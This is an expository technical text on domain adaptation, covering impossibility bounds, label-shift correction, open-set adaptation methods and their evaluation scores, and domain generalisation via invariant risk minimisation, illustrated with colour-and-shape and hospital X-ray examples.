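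These constructions rely on domains that barely overlap or on labels that change. But adaptation can still need an enormous amount of data even without those problems, as Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved. Assume covariate shift, a divergence of 0, and source data in which every target input is at least half as common as in the target. Assume also that one of only two models, "always 0" and "always 1", is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would then reveal which one. Without any, no algorithm can achieve a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the source and target examples together number fewer than

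√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, |X| is 2¹⁰⁰. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the algorithm needs about 870 trillion examples.

Suppose half of all possible images have label 1 and half have label 0, with no visible pattern, and the target consists entirely of one half or the other. Source labels are useful only for images that also appear in the target sample. As in the birthday problem, such overlaps are rare until the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possible images.

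Ben-David and Urner also show that, in some settings, most of this huge sample can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source sample can be of ordinary size. Unlabelled target data are therefore provably useful, though they may not be sufficient.

### Overlapping support

Adaptation does sometimes work, so real problems must have some structure that these constructions lack. For instance, the source may cover everything that occurs in the target. Let C be the smallest value of D_S(x) / D_T(x) over all target inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that under covariate shift

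ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C,

because no input that the model gets wrong can be more than 1/C times as common in the target as in the source. A model with a very low source error therefore needs no adaptation. In the image example above, neither of the two permitted models had a low source error, so the guarantee was useless there.

In the colour-and-shape example, C is 15/35 = 0.43. If the labelling function stayed the same, the colour rule's 10% source error could rise to at most 23% on the target, and its actual target error would be 18.6%. If the relationship between colour and label reversed, the error would be 90%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they can confirm that the domains overlap but not that covariate shift holds. Even overlap is hard to confirm for images or text, where estimating C can require unrealistically large samples.

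*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested a method for evaluating predictions under covariate shift by violating its assumptions one at a time, with increasing severity. The method performed reasonably well with weaker overlap and with missing labels in part of the source. But its estimates became increasingly biased when the labelling rule changed, or when a hidden variable affected both the outcomes and which outcomes had labels, and neither of these violations can be detected from unlabelled inputs.

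If covariate shift does hold, unlabelled target data can be indispensable. In a simplified version of a case that Redko and colleagues describe, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common in the source, and the label is 0 for the middle input and 1 for both ends. The developer wants a model with a single cut-off, which cannot label all three correctly. The target contains only 0 and one of the ends. The developer can learn which end it contains from unlabelled target data, but not from any amount of source data.

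### Correcting for label shift

If only the label frequencies have changed, a developer can estimate the new ones without any target labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%, and the developer needs to estimate how many patients really have pneumonia.

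Suppose that on held-out source data the classifier flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without. Under label shift, X-rays of people with pneumonia look the same in January as before, and so do X-rays of people without it, so both rates still apply. If q is the true share of patients with pneumonia, then

0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q),

which gives q = 8.3%. The developer can then retrain the classifier, giving each pneumonia case a weight of 8.3 / 0.1 = 83 and each healthy case a weight of about 0.92.

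With more classes, a confusion matrix replaces the two rates. It records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and the developer solves one equation per class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true frequencies if label shift holds, every target class occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The developer can check invertibility on source data. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its answers differ enough between classes.

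If the classifier's answers differ only slightly between classes, the estimates become unstable. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving the equations can then magnify small errors in the matrix. With two classes, the developer divides by the difference between the two flagging rates. If the classifier flagged 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in the overall share flagged would change q, the estimated share of ill patients, by ten points. Correcting a classifier when nothing has changed can also make it worse, so Lipton and colleagues suggest first testing whether the distribution of its answers has shifted.

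The same two rates also give the target error, so a developer learns more from this result than from any other in this section that uses unlabelled data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves it for populations in which the label frequencies change differently in each group. In the pneumonia example, the classifier misses 40% of the 8.3% who are ill and wrongly flags 0.04% of the rest, so its error is about 3.3%, up from 0.08% in the training population.

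Label shift is also partly testable. After estimating the new label frequencies, the developer can reweight the source examples to match them and compare the reweighted inputs with the target inputs, which should look alike if label shift holds. In the colour-and-shape example, shape and colour agree on 70% of objects with either label, so no change in label frequencies could produce the 30% agreement in the target. The developer can rule out pure label shift without any target labels. Passing the test does not prove label shift, because a target with exactly the same inputs as the source but with every label swapped would also pass, and the best source model would score 10% on it.

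Recent work has relaxed the label shift assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the label frequencies to depend on some of the features, as when a disease becomes more common in some age groups than in others. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also allows the inputs belonging to each class to change in a restricted way, and gives conditions under which unlabelled data still determine the target distribution. One condition is that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

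Estimation has improved too. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports consistently better results than the leading maximum-likelihood methods on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lipton and colleagues tested their own method on the same datasets by artificially changing the class frequencies. Such tests are good evidence that the corrections work when label shift holds, but they provide little evidence of how often it holds in a real hospital.

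### Smoothness and clusters

In Ben-David and Urner's hardest case, the labels had no visible pattern. In practice, similar inputs usually have the same label. If they do, and the domains overlap, a developer can give each target input the label of the most similar source example. Ben-David states an error guarantee for this method under covariate shift.

However, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features grows. Suppose d features each range from 0 to 1 and inputs with different labels are always at least half a unit apart. A version of the earlier lower bound still applies, with 3^d in place of |X|. In the worst case, for the same ε and δ, any algorithm needs at least 46,000 examples with 20 features and more than 10²³ with 100. Ben-David considers such a clean separation "unrealistically optimistic" and prefers a weaker condition, that the boundaries between classes mostly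 pass through regions with few inputs. This is the "cluster assumption" behind many methods that use unlabelled data.

Unlabelled target data can show whether the inputs form clusters, but not whether every input in a cluster has the same label. In the colour-and-shape example, the four kinds of object form perfectly distinct clusters, but each cluster contains both labels. A developer could check for this by labelling a few examples from each cluster.

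All these theorems concern worst cases, which may be rare. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) instead study the best possible algorithm's average performance over a probability distribution of problems. In one of their examples, the label is 1 above an unknown threshold, and the threshold and target inputs are both uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If source inputs lie only below −1 and above 1, they give no information about the threshold, and the lowest achievable average error is 25%. If the source extends inwards to −0.5 and 0.5, this falls to about 6%. Partial overlap therefore helps even though no worst-case guarantee based on C applies.

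They also give a case in which the domains do not overlap at all and adaptation is still easy. The label depends on which side of a sloping line an input lies, and the position of the target inputs reveals the slope. One labelled source example then shows which side has label 1. Judged by the usual divergences, this problem looks very hard, but the best algorithm makes no errors because it is designed around the exact relation between the target's position and its labels. A developer rarely has such precise knowledge, and the average-case results are only as reliable as the assumed distribution over problems.

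### Learners that can refuse

Another line of work lets the algorithm decline to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and either rejects the data or accepts them and returns a classifier with a guarantee on its test error. The learner must accept with high probability whenever the training and test inputs have the same distribution, so it cannot reject everything.

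*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to neural networks. When the training inputs are bounded, its algorithms run as fast as the best known algorithms for learning without a shift. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner that rejects the test data into a procedure for telling training inputs from test inputs. If the learner uses m test inputs, the procedure beats guessing by an amount of order 1/m, so a rejection is evidence that the inputs have changed.

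For a hospital, a reliable refusal could be more useful than a bound that nobody can evaluate. But these learners examine only the inputs. If hospital B's scans had the same distribution as hospital A's but its doctors used different diagnostic criteria, the learner would have to accept. Its guarantee therefore depends on a single model fitting both hospitals well, which is again an assumption about λ.

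## Open-set domain adaptation

Ordinary domain adaptation assumes that both domains contain the same classes, which a developer without target labels cannot check. Suppose hospital A has labelled its chest X-rays as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis, and some of hospital B's unlabelled X-rays come from patients with COVID-19. A model that can output only those three labels will misdiagnose all of these patients. In open-set domain adaptation, the target contains classes that are not among the labelled source classes. The model has to classify examples of the familiar classes and label the rest "unknown".

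### Which classes each domain contains

The term "open-set domain adaptation" has two meanings. Panareda Busto and Gall (2017) introduced it in *Open Set Domain Adaptation* for domains that share only some of their classes. In their version, each domain also contains images from classes that the other lacks, and those in the source are labelled "unknown". Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, dropped the unknown source images because representing "unknown" would require a large and varied collection of them. Their version is now the usual one. Shermin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Network with Multiple Classifiers for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, add that a model trained to match the target's unknown images to the source's may be confused by unknown classes unlike those in the source.

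| Setting | Hospital A's labels | Hospital B's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis |
| Partial | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis | Healthy, pneumonia |
| Open-set (Saito and colleagues) | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 |
| Open-set (Panareda Busto and Gall) | Healthy, pneumonia, "unknown" (such as broken ribs) | Healthy, pneumonia, COVID-19 |
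| Universal | Healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis | Any of the above; the developer does not know which |

For partial adaptation, the developer instead gives less weight to source examples from classes that seem to be missing from the target. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) treats "universal" adaptation as another name for open-set adaptation, while Shermin and colleagues use the term as in the table.

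Open-set adaptation also differs from OOD detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs. According to Garg and colleagues, the difference is that the developer of an OOD detector has no unlabelled sample containing the new class. A detector also does not improve accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed.

### Why ordinary alignment fails

If 40% of target examples belong to new classes and an alignment method such as domain-adversarial training matches all of them to source classes, the model gets that 40% wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Its accuracy may be much lower, because aligning X-rays of a new class such as COVID-19 with those of a source class such as pneumonia can also distort the features the model needs to recognise pneumonia.

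Saito and colleagues used images of digits to measure how alignment affects the recognition of known and unknown classes. The known classes were 0 to 4 and the unknown ones 5 to 9. The images came from two datasets of handwritten digits and one of house numbers. Their baseline classifier rejected an image if every known class seemed improbable. Over three transfers between datasets, it averaged 58% accuracy on known digits and rejected 66% of unknown ones. After domain-adversarial alignment, the same kind of classifier averaged 69% on known digits but rejected only 15% of unknown ones.

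### Assigning target images, then moving the source

Panareda Busto and Gall's method alternates between estimating which target images belong to which class and finding a map that aligns the source features with the target features.

1. Average the features of each source class. The source images labelled "unknown" count as one more class.
2. Assign each target image to a class or set it aside as an outlier. Assigning an image to a class costs the squared distance between the image's features and the class average. Setting it aside costs r, which is halfway between the smallest and largest of these squared distances. The method minimises the total cost, with at least one image going to every class.
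3. Find the matrix W that brings the class averages closest to the images assigned to them. This means minimising ½ Σ ‖W·S − T‖² over all assigned pairs, where S is a class average and T the features of a target image.
4. Apply W to the source features and repeat from step 1. The process usually settles within three to five rounds.
5. Train a classifier on the moved source images and use it to label every target image.

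For example, suppose each image has a single feature. In the source, cups average 1 and chairs average 3. (The example leaves out the source's "unknown" class.) The target contains a cup at 1.5, a chair at 4.5 and a lamp, which is new, at 20. The squared distances range from 0.25 to 361, so r is about 181. The lamp is closest to the chairs, but its squared distance from them is 289, which is more than r, so the method sets it aside. Multiplying the source features by 1.5 then moves the class averages exactly onto the target cup and chair. If the method had assigned the lamp to the chairs, the best map would have multiplied the features by 3.9, moving the cup average to 3.9 and the chair average to 11.8.

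Because the rejection cost is relative, the method can reject a new object in one round and assign it to a known class in a later one. For example, it would reject a lamp at 9 in the first round. In the second round the chairs have moved to 4.5, and assigning the lamp to them has a lower cost than rejecting it.

The main test used Office-31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Ten classes occurred in both domains, ten others made up the unknown class in the source, and the remaining 11 made up the unknown class in the target. Accuracy averaged over the ten shared classes and the unknown class was 68.3% without adaptation, 77.4% with domain-adversarial training and 82.9% with the new method. When both domains contained only the shared classes, the figures were 87.0%, 91.6% and 93.7%. Setting images aside contributed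 little, since a version that assigned every target image to some class, including "unknown", still scored 82.6%.

The unknown source images contributed more, but mainly in the final step. Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*, found that leaving them out of the assignments lowered accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.3%. A final classifier trained on the ten known classes alone rejected images by a threshold and scored 75.0%. This supports the complaint that the method depends on images a developer may not have.

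The method remained accurate with many unknown images. With 200 known images in each domain, Panareda Busto and colleagues raised the number of unknown ones from 20 to 400. The unadapted classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 48%, while their method's stayed between 80% and 83%. The method was more sensitive to its initial assignments. When half of these were correct and the rest random, 73% were correct at the end, compared with 24% when only a tenth were correct initially.

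### Letting the features align or reject

Saito and colleagues' method needs no unknown source images. It has a feature generator, which turns an image into features, and a classifier with one output for each of the K known classes and an extra output for "unknown". Training does three things:

- Source images train both parts to predict the correct known class.
- Target images train the classifier to give "unknown" a probability of 0.5.
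- The same target images train the generator to move that probability away from 0.5, in either direction.

If p is the probability of "unknown" for a target image, the loss is

L = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The classifier is trained to reduce this loss and the generator to increase it, through the same gradient reversal layer that Ganin and colleagues used. The generator can therefore lower p, which aligns the image with the source classes, or raise p, which rejects it. Ordinary alignment only allows the generator to lower p. It corresponds to training the classifier to give "unknown" a probability of 1, and Saito and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as they raised this training value from 0.5 towards 1.

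The generator raises p if it starts above 0.5 and lowers it if it starts below, because the slope of L with respect to the classifier's raw score for "unknown" is p − 0.5. Images that resemble source images tend to start with a low p, because the classifier has learned to give source images a known class. Shermin and colleagues object that an image of a new class may also start below 0.5, in which case training pulls it further towards the known classes. They report that on some tasks the method had difficulty outperforming a classifier without adaptation.

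On the digits, Saito and colleagues' method averaged 82% on known classes and 86% on unknown ones, far better than alignment followed by a threshold. They also tested it on VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. Six kinds of vehicle were known, and the unknown classes included horses, knives and people. The method rejected 90% of the unknown images, compared with 42% for domain-adversarial alignment with a threshold, and was slightly more accurate on the vehicles (61% compared with 58%).

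Most of those unknown objects look nothing like vehicles, which makes the task easier, but the model classified some photographs of people and horses as motorcycles, probably because photographs of motorcycles often include a rider. The method also did badly in one test with no change of domain, where the labelled and unlabelled house numbers came from the same dataset. It rejected only 19% of the unknown digits, while a simple threshold classifier rejected 68%. Applying the threshold classifier to the features that the method had learned raised this to 93%. The features had separated the unknown digits well, but the "unknown" output did not reflect that separation.

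### Weighting the target examples

Many later methods replace the fixed value of 0.5 with a separate weight for each target example. Separate to Adapt (STA) estimates the probability w that an example belongs to a known class, then multiplies that example's part of the domain-classification loss by w. An X-ray with w = 0.9 counts nine times as much in the alignment as one with w = 0.1. STA bases w on the example's similarity to the closest source class. Shermin and colleagues also consider how unlike the unknown class the example appears.

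Xu and Klabjan (2021), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Extreme Value Theory*, use the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model divides its probability among many classes. They intend high-entropy examples to count less in the alignment. To decide which examples to reject, they fit a distribution to the highest entropies among the source examples and check where each target example's entropy falls on it. On the hardest digit transfer, from house numbers to handwriting, their method averaged 88% accuracy over the known classes and the unknown class, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. Like Panareda Busto and Gall, they used source examples of unknown classes.

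In *Against Adversarial Learning*, Mao, Shen and Chung (2020) begin by labelling every target example "unknown". They train one classifier to predict this label, while weighted alignment moves target examples that resemble the source towards the known classes. Once the classifier predicts a known class for an example, they stop training it to label that example unknown.

Weighting keeps new classes out of the alignment but does little to move their features away from those of the known classes. *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (Jang, Na and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a domain classifier with three outputs: source, known target and unknown target. The feature extractor is trained to make the first two indistinguishable and the third easy to recognise. Because target examples aren't labelled as known or unknown, each counts as known with weight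 w and as unknown with weight 1 − w.

### Scores that hide the unknown class

Early papers usually reported OS, the average accuracy over the K known classes and the unknown class. If A is the average accuracy on known classes and U the accuracy on the unknown class, then

OS = (K·A + U) / (K + 1).

OS counts all the new classes as one class, however many target examples belong to them. A model with 90% accuracy on each of ten known classes and 10% on the unknown class has an OS of (900 + 10) / 11 = 82.7%. With 25 known classes it would be 86.9%, although the model would be no better at rejecting examples from new classes. If 40% of the target examples were new, the model would be right on only 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of them all.

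Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, proposed the harmonic mean instead:

HOS = 2AU / (A + U).

For the same model, HOS is 2 × 90 × 10 / 100 = 18%, whatever the number of known classes. A model that never predicts "unknown" scores 0. HOS has since become a standard score. For example, *Recall and Refine* (2024), a method for source-free open-set adaptation, uses it.

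The choice of score can change which method looks best. The table averages the Office-31 accuracies listed by Mao and colleagues over six transfers, and its last column gives the harmonic mean of the two averages. OpenMax estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class but does not adapt to the target.

| Method | Known classes | Unknown class | OS | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
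| No adaptation | 84.4% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 87.6% | 76.4% | 86.6% | 81.6% |
| OpenMax | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Saito and colleagues | 91.3% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| STA | 94.1% | 78.2% | 92.9% | 85.4% |
| Mao and colleagues | 97.7% | 80.4% | 96.1% | 88.2% |

Mao and colleagues' method beats OpenMax by seven points on OS, but OpenMax is slightly ahead on the harmonic mean without using any target data. Some entries in the list are slightly inconsistent with one another, so a one-point difference means little. The disappearance of a seven-point lead under another score matters more, because it shows that the newer methods had improved on known classes partly at the expense of the unknown one.

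Bucci and colleagues also re-ran several methods with their original code and settings. The OS scores were between 1.3 and 4.9 points below the published ones, but most of the problem is not visible in OS. STA's OS on Office-31 fell by only 2.3 points, from 92.9% to 90.6%, yet in the re-run it recognised just 50.5% of unknown images, compared with the 78.2% in the table. STA's paper takes the largest of several similarity scores, whereas its code adds them up. Changing the code to match the paper raised HOS from 65.5% to 72.5%.

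The most extreme case was UAN, a method for universal adaptation. On Office-Home, with 25 known classes and 40 unknown ones, it was 75% accurate on known classes but rejected almost none of the unknown samples. Its OS was therefore over 72%, while its HOS was 0.1%.

Bucci and colleagues' own method rotates images, trains a network to predict the rotation, and treats a target image as known if the network predicts confidently. Its HOS was 85.9% on Office-31 and 66.2% on Office-Home, about two points above Saito and colleagues' method on both. Jang and colleagues later reached 88.1% and 68.7% with the same type of network. When they kept STA's weights but replaced its alignment with their own, HOS on Office-31 rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, so pushing unknown examples away seems to matter more than the exact weights. In their comparison, plain domain-adversarial training scored 75.9% on Office-31,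 better than STA, even though STA was designed to avoid the faults of domain-adversarial training.

HOS has its own bias, because it weights known and unknown accuracy equally, however common the new classes are. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a new disease. A model with 90% accuracy on known diseases and 30% on the new one has an HOS of 45%, while a model with 60% on both has an HOS of 60%. Yet the first model is right for 89% of patients and the second for only 60%. A hospital might still prefer the second during an epidemic, but it would need both accuracies to decide.

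### What unlabelled data reveal about a new class

All these methods rely on a guess about which target examples are new. Garg and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed because, given the impossibility results for domain adaptation, it can't be solved reliably without assumptions about how the known classes have changed and how the new class relates to them.

Even a strong assumption about the known classes is not enough to single out one explanation of the target. In the colour-and-shape example, suppose that objects with labels 0 and 1 look the same as in the source and are still equally common, but the target also contains a new class. The developer sees only how often each combination of colour and shape occurs. The table gives two explanations that fit the same target frequencies.

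| Object | Share of target | Known, if 40% is new | New, if 40% is new | Known, if 70% is new | New, if 70% is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 21% | 21% | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Round, green | 49% | 9% | 40% | 4.5% | 44.5% |
| Square, red | 9% | 9% | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Square, green | 21% | 21% | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The new class may consist entirely of round, green objects, or it may be larger and include every kind of object. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the general argument in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. If we multiply the share of every known class by a number ρ between 0 and 1 and assign the remainder to the new class, the distribution of unlabelled inputs stays the same, but the new class's share rises from π to 1 − ρ(1 − π). In the table, π is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, so the share rises to 0.7.

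A few labels would resolve this ambiguity. If 70% of the target data belongs to new classes, then so do half of the round, red objects, and the chance that ten of those objects picked at random all belong to known classes is about 0.1%.

Without labels, the developer has to assume something about the new class. Garg and colleagues prove that its share is identifiable only if some region of inputs contains no new examples and allows the known classes to be told apart. This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. They give two stronger ones, either of which is enough:

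- For every known class, there are inputs that only that class produces.
- The new class never produces an input that a known class could also produce.

The idea behind such conditions is to find a region without new examples and measure how much rarer it is in the target than in the source. In the colour-and-shape example, a developer who knew that no new object was round and red could divide the share of round red objects in the target by their share in the source. This gives 21 / 35 = 60%, so 40% of the target must be new.

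PULSE, a method by Garg and colleagues, estimates how the relative frequencies of the known classes have changed and resamples the source to match. The target is then a mixture of the resampled source and the new class, and PULSE trains a classifier to separate the two. On seven datasets of images, text and biological or medical data, it improved target accuracy by 10 to 25% over open-set adaptation methods. The comparison favours PULSE because it assumes that the known classes look the same in both domains, and the researchers built the datasets to make this true.

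Liu and colleagues object that conditions of this kind are hard to enforce and fail for many common distributions. Two bell curves, for example, overlap everywhere. They assume instead that the density of every class, including the new one, has the form

f_k(x) = f_0(x) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x)),

where f_0 is the density of one known class, φ(x) is a list of features chosen by the developer, and α_k and β_k are numbers to estimate. Bell curves of equal width satisfy this when φ(x) is simply x. The assumption rules out most of the rival explanations: if the new class is really one bell curve, the rivals mix it with the known classes and no longer have the required form. Liu and colleagues prove that the class shares are then identifiable, under mild conditions, and derive what they believe are the first valid confidence intervals for them. But those intervals cover only sampling error. If the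 new class does not have the assumed form, collecting more data will not correct the estimate.

The neural methods of Jang and colleagues and of Xu and Klabjan make a less formal assumption, that the model will be less certain about new classes than about known ones. A COVID-19 X-ray that closely resembles pneumonia would violate this, as would an ordinary pneumonia X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner. The colour-and-shape example also violates it. A model fitted to the source is 75% confident about both round, green objects and square, red ones. If 40% of the target is new, 82% of the round, green objects belong to the new class and none of the square, red ones do, but the model's predictions have the same entropy for both. The developer can find the new class only by noticing that round, green objects have risen from 15% of the source to 49% of the target, so an OOD detector built from source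 data alone would miss it.

Some methods also assume that new classes exist. Bucci and colleagues split the target data at the average score and treat everything below it as unknown. If hospital B had no new diseases, the method would still train on many of its patients as unknown cases. A developer who isn't sure that the target contains new classes should also test the method on data that has none.

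### Naming a class without source examples

Vision-language models such as CLIP change what counts as an unknown class. They compare images with written descriptions, so a developer can add a class by naming it, without any labelled source images. If hospital B suspects that some of its patients have COVID-19, it can add "COVID-19" to the list of possible answers. How well this works depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and the pretraining data may have included many examples of a class that the source data lacks.

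Adding class names reduces the open-set problem but does not remove it. Suppose again that 40% of target examples belong to classes missing from the source, and that the developer can name classes covering 30 of those 40 percentage points. If the model must choose a name for every image, adding these names raises its highest possible accuracy from 60% to 90%. The remaining 10% belong to classes the developer did not anticipate, and to recognise them the model still needs an "unknown" answer and a rule for when to give it.

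## Generalising from several source domains

Domain generalisation methods have no target data, so they must rely on an assumption about how unseen domains resemble the source domains. Several sources are more useful than one because the differences between them show what can change from one domain to another.

### Two sources instead of one

Suppose the developer in the colour-and-shape example has two labelled sources of equal size. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% of the time in the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. In the target, which the developer has never seen, colour matches the label 10% of the time.

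| Object | Chance of label 1, 90% source | Chance of label 1, 80% source | Chance of label 1, pooled sources | Chance of label 1, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 96.4% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 25% |
| Round, green | 25% | 42.9% | 34.6% | 96.4% |
| Square, red | 75% | 57.1% | 65.4% | 3.6% |
| Square, green | 3.6% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 75% |

In the pooled data, most red objects have label 1 and most green ones have label 0, whatever their shape. ERM therefore still learns the colour rule, which scores 85% on new objects from the source domains and 10% on the target domain. The shape rule would score 75% on both.

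A developer who keeps the sources separate can see that colour is a less stable predictor of the label than shape, which pooling would hide. A red object has label 1 with a probability of 90% in one source and 80% in the other, while for a round object the probability is 75% in both. But the data don't show that the probability for red objects could fall as far as 10%, or that the probability for round objects will stay at 75%.

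### What replaces target data

One option is the average-risk approach described earlier, which treats domains as random draws from a distribution over domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, which Muandet and colleagues followed with another in 2013. Both assume that the domains are similar, possibly after a learned transformation, and aim for low average error over future domains.

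If domains are random draws, the number of sources matters as well as the number of examples. Suppose the correlation between colour and label reverses in 10% of domains. With two sources, there is an 81% chance that neither contains a reversal, and a million more examples from each would not change that. With ten sources, the chance is still 35%. The developer needs 29 sources for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal.

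Mohri and colleagues (2019) instead assumed that the target is a mixture of the sources. A model's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its errors on the sources, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Choosing the model with the lowest worst source error therefore gives the lowest such limit for every mixture. In the example this is again the colour rule, with a worst source error of 20% against 25% for the shape rule. That is the right choice if the assumption holds, because colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of the two sources. But the actual target is far outside that range. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, minimising the worst source error amounts to minimising a weighted average of the source errors, so the method is closely related to ERM.

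Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, extend the guarantee to targets that are merely close to a mixture. They adapt a result by Albuquerque and colleagues, which has the same form as the bound for domain adaptation:

ε_T(h) ≤ (average source error) + ½ (divergence between the target and the nearest mixture) + ½ (largest divergence between two sources) + (average λ).

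This partly justifies the popular technique of training a domain-adversarial network to make the sources indistinguishable from one another. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the original bound doesn't support this technique, because it contains no divergence between sources. The new bound does contain one, but aligning the sources need not bring the target any closer to them, and the developer can't measure how far away the target is. For the colour rule in the example, the four terms are 15%, 35%, 5% and 50%, which add up to 105%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

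The remaining option is to assume that some relation between features and label is the same in every domain, including unseen ones. A developer who assumes this may prefer the shape rule, because they have a reason to reject a feature even if it works well in every source domain.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find such a relation. The model has two parts: Φ turns each input into features, and w predicts the label from those features. With L_i as the average loss in source i, the objective is

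minimise over Φ and w: Σ L_i(w, Φ), on condition that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every source.

IRM searches for features that predict well and for which the same predictor is optimal in every source. If the features included colour, the best predictor in the 90% source would give colour more weight than the best predictor in the 80% source, so no single w could be optimal in both.

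In the colour-and-shape example, Φ only determines which of the four kinds of object are treated alike. There are 15 ways of grouping them, but in only three is each group's chance of label 1 the same in both sources. One groups the objects by shape, one puts them all together, and one separates objects whose shape and colour agree from those whose shape and colour conflict. The last two are useless for prediction because every group has a 50% chance of label 1, so IRM groups the objects by shape.

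This works only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, as the usual training losses do. If the loss only counted errors, colour would also pass the test, because predicting 1 for red objects is the best colour-based rule in both sources.

The condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each source. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Φ now produces the model's final score, and a dummy multiplier w, fixed at 1, scales that score:

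minimise over Φ: Σ [ L_i(Φ) + γ · (slope of L_i(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in some source, the slope of the loss with respect to the scale isn't zero there, and training adds a penalty. Suppose a model uses only colour and gives red objects the pooled probability of 85%. This is too low for the 90% source and too high for the 80% source, so the slopes are −0.087 and +0.087. A model that uses only shape and gives a probability of 75% has a slope of zero in both sources.

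However, with the standard logarithmic loss, the penalty on the colour model is only 0.015γ. The colour model's losses over the two sources add up to 0.85, against 1.12 for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower total of losses and penalty only if γ is above about 19. Accuracy on held-out source data gives the developer no reason to set γ so high, because the colour model is more accurate on that data.

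Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, the image version of the same problem. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
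| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, even though IRM's training did not identify colour as the problem. IRM did need a label showing which source each image came from. Randomly splitting one dataset into two "sources" would not have worked, because both halves would have had the same distribution.

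### When invariance in the sources is misleading

A relation that is stable across the sources may still change in the target. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many sources IRM needs to avoid this. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation between d_e "environmental" features and the label changes between domains. The learner has unlimited data from E sources, but the data contain only a scrambled version of the features. If the scrambling is linear and IRM looks for linear features, the best solution to its objective is the best invariant predictor if and only if E is greater than d_e. With fewer sources, the solution relies on environmental features and has a lower source error than the invariant predictor.

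An unstable feature can look stable across sources. Suppose there are two sources and two environmental features, colour and texture, each measured as a number. Colour predicts the label in the first source and is pure noise in the second, while texture is noise in the first and predicts the label in the second. If the strength of the signal and the amount of noise are the same in both sources, the sum of the two numbers has exactly the same relation to the label in each. IRM therefore does not rule out this sum, but it predicts the wrong label in a target where both features' relations to the label reverse. A third source with a different pattern would show that the sum is unstable. Images may have thousands of environmental features, in which case a developer would need thousands of sources.

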